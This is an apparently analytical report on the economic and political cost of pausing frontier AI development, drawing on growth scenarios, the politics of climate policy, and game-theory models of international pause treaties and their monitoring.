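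The same companies are also on both sides of many deals. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic has promised six suppliers more than $500 billion over a decade, and it must pay for many parts of these commitments whether or not it uses what it ordered. As these commitments grow, a pause that left the equipment idle would become more expensive for Anthropic, but for the economy as a whole, the payments only move money from Anthropic to its suppliers.

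### The pause cost when AI is ten times larger

Suppose the pause begins when AI is worth $1 trillion a year instead of $100 billion. If value would triple in a year without a pause and double with one, as in the earlier example, the pause costs ten times as much that year, or $378 billion. But growth may have slowed by then. If value would double without a pause and grow 1.8-fold with one, the pause costs only $82 billion. That is about twice the original $38 billion, but only 6% of what AI would have produced that year without a pause, compared with 21% in the earlier example.

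| Value of AI at the start | Growth without a pause | Growth with a pause | Pause cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 3-fold | 2-fold | $38 billion |
| $1 trillion | 3-fold | 2-fold | $378 billion |
| $1 trillion | 2-fold | 1.8-fold | $82 billion |
| $1 trillion | 2-fold | 1.9-fold | $41 billion |

AI is ten times larger in the last row than in the first, but the pause costs almost the same. A large industry is therefore not enough to make a pause expensive. New models must also add a lot beyond what existing ones would have achieved as they spread.

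The difference grows after the pause ends. In the $378 billion case, AI's yearly value is by then $1 trillion lower than it would have been, and in the $82 billion case it is $200 billion lower. If companies never catch up, the second year costs another $1.8 trillion in the larger case and about $290 billion in the smaller one.

### Reasons the cost might stop rising

If existing models can do years more useful work, as the Semafor columnist expects, D stays close to G. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause development for a couple of years, and the group still expects very fast growth. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the columnist, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Existing models could plausibly support years of growth because most firms have barely begun to use AI, but neither Kokotajlo nor the columnist has tested the idea. Robots could supply some of that growth, since existing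 models may already be good enough to control machines for some manual work. But engineers train robots on the same kinds of chips as language models, so a pause that restricted chips would slow robot development too.

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues in Mint that businesses are slow to adopt AI and that data centres should be built more slowly to give them and regulators time to adapt. He does not want to stop AI development. He contrasts the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October with his own bank, which still has no chatbot that can sort out a money transfer, and asks why AI companies use so much computing power on abilities that only a few customers can fully use. His proposal would make AI more expensive to use, whereas a pause that moved chips from training to inference would make it cheaper.

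Slow adoption has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for the pause cost. Rajan's bank may have neglected to connect a capable model to its payment system, in which case a better model would not help much and the bank's customers would lose little from a pause. Or the bank may have tried today's models and found them too unreliable to trust with customers' money. The next model may then be reliable enough to use, and customers would lose a lot from a pause even though few banks use AI now. The Census figures fit either explanation. A survey that asked firms why they had not adopted AI, and what would change their minds, would be more useful for estimating the pause cost than one that only counted users.

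An investment bust would also lower the cost of a pause. The largest data-centre owners lost almost $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter results, according to the Financial Times, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it depends on investors to keep training larger models.

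If investors stopped funding frontier training, a pause would give up only the models that companies could still afford to build, perhaps very few. A bust might also put some AI companies out of business and leave their customers without a service, making AI less valuable. Either way, a pause would cost less. But Anthropic's share sale went ahead a few weeks after the October sell-off, so investors have become choosier without abandoning the industry.

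### Two sets of growth scenarios

Wachter and Wachter use investment to estimate how productive companies must expect AI to be. In 2022 the five firms spent $155 billion. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned about $620 billion of it. Now suppose AI's productivity rises by a factor of m, so that it pays to own m times as much equipment. The firms must buy the difference, make up for the quarter that wears out, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. In total they spend:

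$620 billion × (1.75m − 0.75)

The five firms' spending over 2024–2027, including forecasts, totals $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7. This is the gain the companies need to break even, and they may have misjudged it.

The paper then allows for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty. There is a 25% chance of no further jump, in which case AI makes the economy about 5% larger by 2030 than it was before the boom. There is a 50% chance of one further jump, which makes it 20% larger, and a 25% chance of two, which make it 58% larger.

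Wachter and Wachter do not discuss a pause, but their scenarios suggest what one might cost. If a pause prevented every further jump, the reduction in the size of the economy in 2030 would be zero in the first scenario, about 14% of its pre-boom size in the second, and about 53% in the third. The probability-weighted average is about 20%. That is probably too high for a pause that leaves existing models in use, because some of the jumps might come from better ways of using those models. If there is no further jump, yearly investment eventually falls to $441 billion, less than half the estimate for 2027, even though the first jump was real.

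*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of scenarios. Jones is the economist whose method gave the value of reducing risk. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper, which presents its scenarios as illustrations and attaches no probabilities to them. Its model separates what AI can do from how widely people use it, and a pause would mainly restrict what AI can do.

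| | Mid-2026 | 2030, modest | 2030, substantial | 2030, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| The same, if AI could still affect only 14% of work | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Economy compared with a world without AI | – | 1.6% larger | 8.3% larger | 32.4% larger |

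Korinek and colleagues supply the first two rows and the last. The third row multiplies the first two, and the fourth repeats the calculation with AI's abilities held at their present level while people keep adopting it. Holding abilities at that level removes 30% of the work done with AI in the modest scenario, 53% in the substantial one and 72% in the extreme one. People who expect AI to change the economy the most should therefore expect a pause to cost the most, both in dollars and as a share of AI's value.

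The fourth row is only a rough guide to the loss from a pause. The 14% comes from what people were already doing with Anthropic's models in late 2025, and existing models can probably do more than that, so the calculation may exaggerate the loss. But firms might adopt AI more slowly if it stopped improving, which would increase the loss.

The paper is also relevant to the comparison with electricity. AI speeds up research in all three scenarios, but this adds less than 1% to workers' productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments. The paper describes this as a probable underestimate because its model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Even so, nearly all the growth in its scenarios comes from AI doing office work, some of which existing models can already do.

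### Cost in dollars and cost relative to risk

A pause that costs ten times as much is equally good value if it removes ten times as much risk. By Jones's method, the $38 billion pause is worthwhile for Americans if it lowers each person's risk of dying by about 1 in 90,000. The required reduction is about 1 in 42,000 for the $82 billion pause and about 1 in 9,000 for the $378 billion pause.

Suppose a pause today would lower each American's risk by 1 in 10,000. That reduction is worth $1,000 a person, or $340 billion in total, about nine times the pause's $38 billion cost. If AI's value triples every year, it will be ten times larger in a little over two years, and a pause then might cost $378 billion. If that later pause lowered each person's risk by 1 in 1,000, the benefit would be $3.4 trillion, again about nine times the cost. If it lowered the risk by only 1 in 5,000, twice the reduction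 from a pause today, the benefit would be $680 billion, less than twice the cost.

The risk that a pause removes could rise or fall as AI improves. More capable models can do more damage, and, as Amodei argues, researchers may learn more from studying them. But a pause of this kind leaves existing models in use, so it doesn't reduce the danger from them. If companies released a very dangerous model before the pause began, the pause would cost more than an earlier one and might prevent less harm. Developers might also find cheap ways to make new models safe, leaving little risk for a pause to remove.

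Analysts can update their estimates of AI's revenue every quarter, but no comparable record exists for the risk a pause would avoid. Estimates of that risk rest mostly on expert opinion, and they differ by factors of a thousand or more. This gap is much larger than the tenfold rise in cost in the example, so people who agree about the cost can still disagree about whether a later pause would be less worthwhile.

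## Who supports or opposes limits as an industry grows

In 2010, two Texas oil refiners paid for much of the campaign for a ballot measure to suspend California's climate law. Companies that made, installed or invested in clean energy helped defend the law, and voters rejected the measure. California had supported renewable power since the 1970s, which helped create those companies. Political scientists have built a theory on cases like this one, in which governments first fund an industry that would gain from limits on emissions, and the industry then helps them pass and defend those limits.

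### Subsidies first, limits later

A limit on emissions usually costs a few companies a lot and benefits everyone else a little. Suppose a carbon price costs ten power companies $100 million each and is worth $150 to each of 10 million people. The public gains $500 million more than the companies lose. But each company could spend $10 million on lobbyists and still save $90 million if they defeated the price, while few people would give up an evening to campaign for $150.

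Subsidies create more companies with a lot to gain from limits, because a limit on coal power means more customers for solar power. Jonas Meckling and three colleagues made this argument in the journal Science under the slogan "carrots buy sticks". According to *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), their university's account of the article, they would accept less efficient policies at first to get stricter ones sooner. Their main evidence comes from 54 countries, states and provinces that had put a price on carbon before 2013. Nearly two thirds of them had first guaranteed a market or a price for renewable power, according to Grist's *Want a global carbon price*.

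That figure leaves out the places that supported renewable power and never adopted a carbon price. If two thirds of the places without a carbon price had also supported renewable power, the subsidies would have made no visible difference to whether a place adopted one. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. But governments may adopt easy policies before hard ones without the easy policies making the hard ones more likely.

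Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, set a more demanding test. A researcher should show what was blocking a stricter policy, how an earlier policy removed that obstacle, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is hard. Their examples, both here and in the published version, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), are California and Germany. Large German utilities resisted renewable power, so subsidies went to new manufacturers and investors, who became a strong lobby for the policy.

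The German government also had to pacify opponents. The surcharge that paid for the subsidies rose from about €36 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €53 in 2013, and after public criticism the government began to replace fixed prices with auctions. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which together used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were exempt from at least part of the surcharge. Germany raised its targets for renewable power several times in these years, but solar panels were also getting much cheaper, so the lobby was not solely responsible for the increases.

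Other political scientists explain support and opposition by what people own. Limits on emissions reduce the value of coal mines and oil fields, while a warmer climate reduces the value of beach houses and farms in dry regions. The owners on each side press the government to protect their property, and the side with more valuable property usually has more influence. A limit that shrinks the coal industry therefore weakens its resistance to the next limit, while delay leaves it strong. Owners who can adapt may change sides, as some carmakers did once they expected to profit from electric cars. People in coal towns cannot adapt as easily, so they will fight limits harder.

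### The American tax credits

The United States offers a test of whether an industry created by subsidies can defend them. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, President Biden's main climate law, offered tax credits for clean power, factories and electric cars, worth up to $730 billion over ten years. By spring 2025 companies had announced more than $165 billion of investment in clean-energy factories. Oil & Gas 360's *Republican lawmakers face clean energy conundrum as they work on tax bill* reports that over three quarters of it was going to districts with Republican representatives. According to Grist, a former Republican energy regulator wrote in 2024 that repeal of the solar credit was "extremely unlikely" even if his party won.

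In January, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) listed 32 House Republicans who might resist full repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy subsidies. In March, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits, but by mid-May only 14 of them were still doing so publicly. Business groups were also lobbying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported warnings that Pennsylvania, which had helped to elect Trump, could lose about $1.3 billion in private investment.

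On 22 May the House voted 215 to 214 to end most of the credits early. Thirteen of the 14 voted for the bill, and the other missed the vote but had intended to support it. Any one of them could have defeated the bill by voting no. Buddy Carter of Georgia voted yes although the law had brought seven projects and 4,462 jobs to his district. In July the Senate passed its version 51 to 50 and the House approved it 218 to 214, according to pv magazine.

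Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* attributes the vote to party loyalty. The credits were a small part of a bill that also contained Trump's tax cuts and changes to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Many Republicans hold seats so safe that they are more likely to lose to a rival from their own party than to a Democrat. Local jobs gave them a reason to complain about the bill, but voting against it might have ended their careers.

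Voters did little to protect the tax credits either. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new clean-energy projects. People in the nearest fifth were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than those in the farthest fifth to have noticed a project, but no more likely to credit Biden for it. The surveys could have missed a small effect on credit for Biden, though not one much above 7 points. Nationally, 49% gave some credit to their governor and 41% to Biden.

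A second part of the study suggests why. The researchers collected public statements about 327 clean-energy factories and found that governors claimed credit more often than the White House did, while companies thanked governors and local officials more often than the president. However, the surveys were done only two years after the law passed and did not look separately at people who got jobs. DeSmith adds in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that the repeal took place outside the realm of public opinion, so the credits might not have survived even if voters had been more grateful.

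Organised beneficiaries had more success with the details. House leaders kept the biofuel credits to placate some of the objectors. The final law ended the credits for electric car buyers from September 2025 and for wind and solar farms not finished by the end of 2027. It kept most support for nuclear and geothermal power and for makers of solar and battery parts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025). Geothermal companies use much of the same technology as oil and gas drillers, and Trump's energy secretary had spoken up for them. An industry could apparently keep its support if party leaders did not object to it.

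Kupzok (2025), in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, still defends the strategy as the most promising way to build lasting support, because it attracts both clean industries and polluting ones that could become clean. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes these polluting industries leaving the fossil-fuel side and joining environmental groups to demand more public spending. But a steelmaker can want a subsidy for a hydrogen furnace without accepting a limit on emissions from steel. The American credits did not limit emissions either. Their repeal shows that an industry may fail to defend its subsidies, but it leaves open whether the industry would have helped to pass a limit.

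### Growth in the industry that a pause would restrict

Solar companies gain when governments restrict coal. A pause would restrict AI companies themselves, so more people stand to lose from one as the industry grows. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November gave many new investors a stake in its profits. Amazon and Google would lose as both part-owners and suppliers if Anthropic stopped growing. Chipmakers, builders and electricity companies have orders that depend on further growth.

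The imbalance between losers and winners could be as large as in the carbon price example. Investors recently valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so a pause that cut its value by a fifth would cost its owners $300 billion. In the earlier example, a pause that lowered each American's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000 was worth $340 billion to the public. The public would gain more than the owners lost, but each person's gain would be worth $1,000 and would come as a slight reduction in risk that nobody can see.

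AI companies and investors are already spending on American elections. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is funding both sides, though unequally, and they disagree over regulation much milder than a pause.

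These sums are small for OpenAI and Anthropic, which together take in $100 million about every eight hours at their third-quarter 2026 revenue. They could spend many times more if Congress seriously considered a pause. It is uncertain how much influence the money would buy, because campaign spending is only one reason candidates win.

The repeal of the tax credits suggests that growth would not protect an industry if the president and his party wanted to restrict it. At present Trump opposes even mild restrictions on AI. AI companies also have an easier task than the solar companies did, because they could prevent a pause by persuading a minority of senators. Republicans ended the credits through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas a law imposing a pause would normally need 60 votes and a treaty would need two thirds.

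Some growth creates firms that would lose less from a pause. A hospital that relies on an existing model would keep it, and a data-centre owner could rent out more chips for inference, though probably at lower prices. Like the carmakers that switched to electric cars, these firms might accept a limit on training if they could earn a good income under it.

A government could also copy the climate sequence more directly by funding industries that would gain from a limit on AI. Companies that test models, track chips or make inference-only hardware would get more business under a pause. These industries are starting from very little. Estimated worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2024 was a little over $100 million, about one two-thousandth of what the five largest data-centre investors spent on buildings and equipment that year.

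### Data centres, jobs and employees' fears

A growing industry also gains opponents. Local opposition had halted or delayed about $156 billion of American data-centre projects by early 2026, according to a report cited by Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. More than a dozen states had recently considered temporary bans on building data centres. The $156 billion is about a fifth of what the five firms expect to spend worldwide this year, but this comparison overstates the effect of the opposition, because large projects take several years and a developer who is refused in one county can often build in another.

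Much of this opposition would probably fade if data centres brought more money to their neighbours. According to Resources, towns near oil fields and coal mines generally support them, despite the pollution, because they bring good wages, payments to landowners and money for schools. A large solar project in Indiana met strong opposition at first but now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and rent. Data centre developers could hire local workers and stop asking for large tax breaks.

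Blocking data centres is also a poor way to stop frontier training. A company short of chips can limit customers' use or raise prices to keep its research going. Neighbours who object to noise or electricity bills may not mind if the same company trains a more dangerous model in another state.

More people fear losing work to AI than losing control of it. In an Anthropic survey described in *Notes from the other existential risk*, 64% of respondents were worried about job losses. Misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, came last on the list at 27%. Concern about AI in general has risen as the industry has grown. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 50% in 2025.

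A pause would give workers who fear losing their jobs to AI only part of what they want. Employers could keep replacing workers with existing models, and this might become cheaper if AI companies moved chips from research to serving customers. A worker who already competes with a chatbot would gain more from a limit on using AI than from a limit on training it. Campaigners who promised that a pause would save jobs could lose these supporters within a year or two. Still, people can back the same law for different reasons, and an accountant who fears the next model has a direct interest in delaying it.

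Fear of job losses could become much stronger. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment, and much of the worry is therefore about losses that have not happened yet. Resources predicts that unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression would lead voters to reward candidates who run against AI. The industry's growth would then build support for limits, as climate damage does when it reaches people's own property.

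One proposed response to job losses would work against a pause. Resources suggests taxing AI and investing the money in a permanent public fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil revenue, and says Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for one. If the fund paid every citizen a yearly dividend, as Alaska's does, voters would lose income whenever AI's growth slowed. Alaskans already have a similar reason to resist limits on oil drilling.

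AI employees' support for limits is hard to explain with any theory based on income. The more than 1,100 who signed the pacing statement in July work for companies whose growth pays their salaries, and many own shares. They apparently signed because they know the technology well and worry about it. But they favour slowing every company together, which would cost each of them less than if their own employer stopped alone. Coal miners have rarely campaigned to limit coal, even when the limits would apply to every company.

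### Why a freeze would divide AI companies

The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all said they support some kind of slowdown, as has Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI. Smaller firms are more hostile. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes several, and notes that Anthropic gives NPR money. Nick Frosst, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy", because it would favour the few companies that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, advised scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own position.

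David Bellamy works for the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, and puts its model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He fears that after an industry-wide freeze, the company with the strongest model today would dominate the market. He is right if the freeze stops every developer where it stands. If it stops only training beyond the present frontier, his institute could keep working until it caught up, while the leaders could not advance. The leaders would keep their customers and computing power, but their models would gradually lose their advantage. Leaders therefore have a selfish reason to prefer a slowdown that preserves the gap, while followers have one to prefer a limit that lets them catch up.

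Proving that a model is safe would also cost small firms a larger share of their sales. If inspections and audits cost each developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of sales for Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue, and 10% for a company with sales of $200 million. Governments could reduce the difference by exempting small training runs, although a follower trying to reach the frontier would eventually need a large one. Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, told NPR that companies shut out of a market in this way can only sell themselves to a leader or close.

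A joint freeze could make the leading companies more profitable for a while. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training just to stop customers leaving for the other. A company that stops alone loses those customers, but if both stop, each keeps its customers and saves $10 billion a year. Companies might therefore propose a freeze because they worry about safety or because they want to end an expensive race, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is stronger. American competition law treats such agreements with suspicion because they usually leave customers with higher prices or worse products.

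In September 2026 four people who use AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court, accusing them of an illegal deal to slow AI development. They say the deal will delay improvements to the subscriptions that customers pay for, which would be one part of the cost of a pause. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and chief executives can publicly support the same idea without making one. A limit that Congress imposed on every developer would not carry the same legal risk, which gives companies that want to slow down another reason to ask for a law.

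## When cost changes make or break an agreement between states

No legislature can bind both the United States and China the way Congress could bind every American AI company with one law. A treaty between states lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The usual obstacle is free riding, in which a state benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. In the simplest models, free riding often becomes a bigger obstacle as the cost of restraint falls, and fewer states join.

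### A treaty among ten states

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many states a self-enforcing treaty can keep as members. In the simplest version of his game, each of N states chooses whether to restrain itself. A state that does so bears a cost c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b.

If c is below b, each state gains by restraining itself whatever the others do, so states don't need a treaty. If c is above b, a state that restrains itself alone is worse off. If k states restrain themselves together, each gains kb − c, which is positive only when k is larger than c/b. The stable size of the treaty is therefore the first whole number at or above c/b. If c is above N × b, even a treaty among all N states would leave each of them worse off.

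Suppose there are ten states, b is 1 and restraint costs each participating state 4.5. If four states restrained themselves, each would receive 4 and lose 0.5 overall, so they would not do it. If five did, each would gain 0.5 overall. None of the five would want to leave, because the other four would then stop restraining themselves and the state that left would get nothing. No sixth state would want to join, because it already receives 5 without restraining itself and would gain only 1.5 overall as a member.

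| Cost of restraint (c) | What happens | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain | Total if all ten restrained themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | No treaty is possible | – | – | 0 | −10 |
| 8.5 | 9 states join | 0.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 4.5 | 5 states join | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 2 states join | 0.8 | 2 | 17.6 | 88 |
| 0.8 | All ten act without a treaty | – | – | 92 | 92 |

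When the cost falls from 11 to 8.5, a treaty becomes possible and nine states join. Any further fall reduces membership, until the cost drops below 1 and every state restrains itself without a treaty. Cheaper abatement can therefore make a treaty less necessary without increasing its membership, so judging the technology by the number of signatories would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

Membership shrinks because the threat that holds the treaty together becomes weaker. When restraint costs 8.5, nine members can credibly threaten to stop if one of them leaves, since the remaining eight would lose by continuing. When it costs 4.5, the remaining eight would continue because they would still gain 3.5 each, and the deserter would receive 8 instead of the 4.5 it received as a member. Barrett counts only threats that the remaining members would want to carry out. They could vow to abandon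 restraint forever if anyone left, but every state knows in advance that they would then do better to renegotiate.

He also assumes that members always keep their promises. Even then, many states stay out to free ride, so better enforcement against members would not solve the problem. He concludes that states can sustain a worldwide treaty only when it adds little to what they would do without one. In his view, the Montreal Protocol is close to the cheapest case in the table for industrial countries, which needed the treaty mainly to attract poorer countries and to stop production from moving to non-members.

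A lower cost can even leave the world worse off. In the table, the total gain falls from 27.5 to 17.6 when the cost drops from 4.5 to 1.2, because three fewer states restrain themselves. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) gives a larger example, in which 100 countries can pay for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. When the cost per unit drops from 79.5 to 19.5, the number of countries that join the treaty falls from 80 to 20, and the total gain falls from 16,400 to 16,100.

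### What changes when each further cut costs more

In Barrett's first game, a state restrains itself completely or not at all. But emissions cuts usually cost more per tonne the further a country goes, because it makes the cheapest ones first. With such costs, Barrett finds that only three countries join a treaty, whether cuts are cheap or expensive. Lower costs lead every country to cut more, but the treaty itself adds very little. With 100 countries, it raises the total cut from 100 units to 106, while full cooperation would raise it to 10,000.

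Barrett does not think climate treaties will literally have three members. If he slightly relaxes his assumption about credible threats, every country can join, but the more countries join, the less each can promise. That fairly describes the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted five years after he wrote this.

In other models, large treaties are more feasible. Karp and Simon calculate the smallest cost reduction that would support a coalition of any given size. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza find that the size of a stable coalition depends on what non-members do, which changes as abatement becomes cheaper. Sartzetakis (2022), in *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices*, finds that large coalitions become stable only after abatement costs fall substantially, which weakens the incentive to free ride. But countries could then achieve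 the same benefits by acting independently. Sartzetakis and Barrett disagree about whether cheap abatement leads more countries to join a treaty, but in both models a treaty that easily attracts members may not achieve much.

### Treaties to develop a technology

Governments could instead agree to fund research that makes restraint cheap. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett concluded that this would generally not help, because each country would still prefer to let others adopt the new technology unless it was cheap enough to adopt alone. The exception is a technology that becomes more useful to each country as more countries adopt it. An electric lorry, for example, is more useful to a haulage company if neighbouring countries also have charging stations. If this effect is strong enough, countries gain more by joining those that have already adopted the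 technology than by free riding.

*Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, the cost of adopting a technology depends on how much countries spend on developing it. In an example with 20 countries, each country that adopts the technology gives every country a benefit of 1, and adoption costs each adopter 225 divided by total research spending. If the countries together spend 225 on research, adoption costs only 1, so each country is willing to adopt without a treaty. Each pays 11.25 for research and 1 for adoption and receives a benefit of 20, for a net gain of 7.75.

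A group of 16 countries can do slightly better. It spends 60 on research, or 3.75 per member, and adoption costs each member another 3.75. Each member receives 16, pays 7.5 and gains 8.5. If one left, the remaining 15 would gain only about 7.25 each by staying together, so they would return to the first arrangement, in which all 20 countries pay for research and each gains 7.75. The country that left would be 0.75 worse off, so no member leaves. Without the first arrangement to fall back on, only ten countries would join.

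The treaty grows from ten members to 16 because its members have a better alternative to it, not because the technology is cheaper. They adopt the technology at a cost of 3.75, although more research would have lowered the cost to 1. The result depends heavily on the assumption that all 20 countries would share the cost of research if the treaty collapsed. In another stable outcome of the model, no country pays for research. The history of solar power falls between these two outcomes, since a few governments paid most of the early cost and the rest bought cheap panels later.

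### When one outsider can undo the benefit

If nine out of ten equal emitters cut their emissions, the world gets nine tenths of the benefit. A pause in frontier AI might be different, because a single state that kept training could build the dangerous model by itself. Suppose each capable state receives a benefit B if all of them join the pause, and nothing if even one stays out. If pausing costs each state c, each gains B − c when all join. If one state left, every state would lose B, and the others would resume training. The agreement can therefore hold as long as c is no greater than B.

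If the benefit B is 10 and the cost c is 4, each member gains 6. If AI's growth raised the cost to 8, each would still gain 2, but at a cost of 12 the agreement would break down. If the danger had also grown, raising B to 20, each member would gain 8 at a cost of 12, more than at the start. Rising risk can therefore offset rising cost. In Barrett's game, a higher cost can bring in members by making their threats more credible. In this model, it can only reduce the gain, and once the cost exceeds B, every state leaves at once.

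The condition has to hold for every capable state, so the least worried government can prevent a pause that all the others want. Payments between states could help. Suppose a pause would cost two states 8 each, and the first values the benefit at 20 while the second values it at 5. If the first pays the second 4, both gain from pausing. Only two countries matter much at present, which also helps. If training became cheap enough for ten states to reach the frontier, a pause would need ten states to agree instead of two.

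This version exaggerates the harm done by a country several years behind, which could stay out at first without making the pause useless. More seriously, it assumes that a state gains nothing by breaking the agreement. Officials who fear handing China a decisive advantage believe the opposite. Even if breaking the agreement gave no such advantage, a state that expects others to keep training has no reason to pause, so a race is also a stable outcome.

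### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest, even when winning the race brings an advantage. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control of its system, which would harm both. A safe win has a value of 1, and C is how bad a loss of control would be on the same scale, so a C of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

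For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest that the stronger side usually wins, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses, and if it is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between the thresholds, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Both thresholds are lower if losing matters less. For example, they are about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning.

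The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, because it has more to gain from racing while the other pauses. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both made the same choice, it would join a mutual pause once C reached about 0.4, but its rival would join only once C reached about 2.8.

The model leaves out the pause cost, because both states eventually get the same chance of winning after a pause as after a race. If pausing cost each state a tenth of the value of a safe win, the lower threshold for equal rivals would rise from about 1.6 to about 2.4. Two governments that put C at 2 would accept a pause without this cost but not with it. As in the game where every state must join, they would need to become more worried about AI as the pause cost rose.

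Roussel and his co-authors think governments are becoming more worried. They cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of this evidence is two or three years old, and it shows little about the two governments that would have to pause. In September 2026 the American president dismissed the need for guardrails. Two of the co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and each state in its game chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks a promise.

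### How growing computing power shortens a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, focuses on the response window, the time a state has to react after a rival secretly breaks a pause. In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind a leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its progress at the start comes from copying the leader and less remains to copy as the gap closes.

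When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that begins later in the pause starts with more chips and catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme begins at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it begins after one year and 5.74 months if it begins after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect a programme that starts later, so they must search harder to have the same chance of finding it.

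Gan assigns each country a score for each outcome. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. A country that stays paused while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other restarts its own programme and both end up in a race. A country that cheats therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, and a 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

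Each country also has to pay for the monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on inspections. The table shows the cost of sufficient monitoring rising past that limit.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost to each country | Will both pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
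| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation lasts until month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. A country that needed two months to restart its programme after a warning could cooperate only until month 10.9. The same would happen if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

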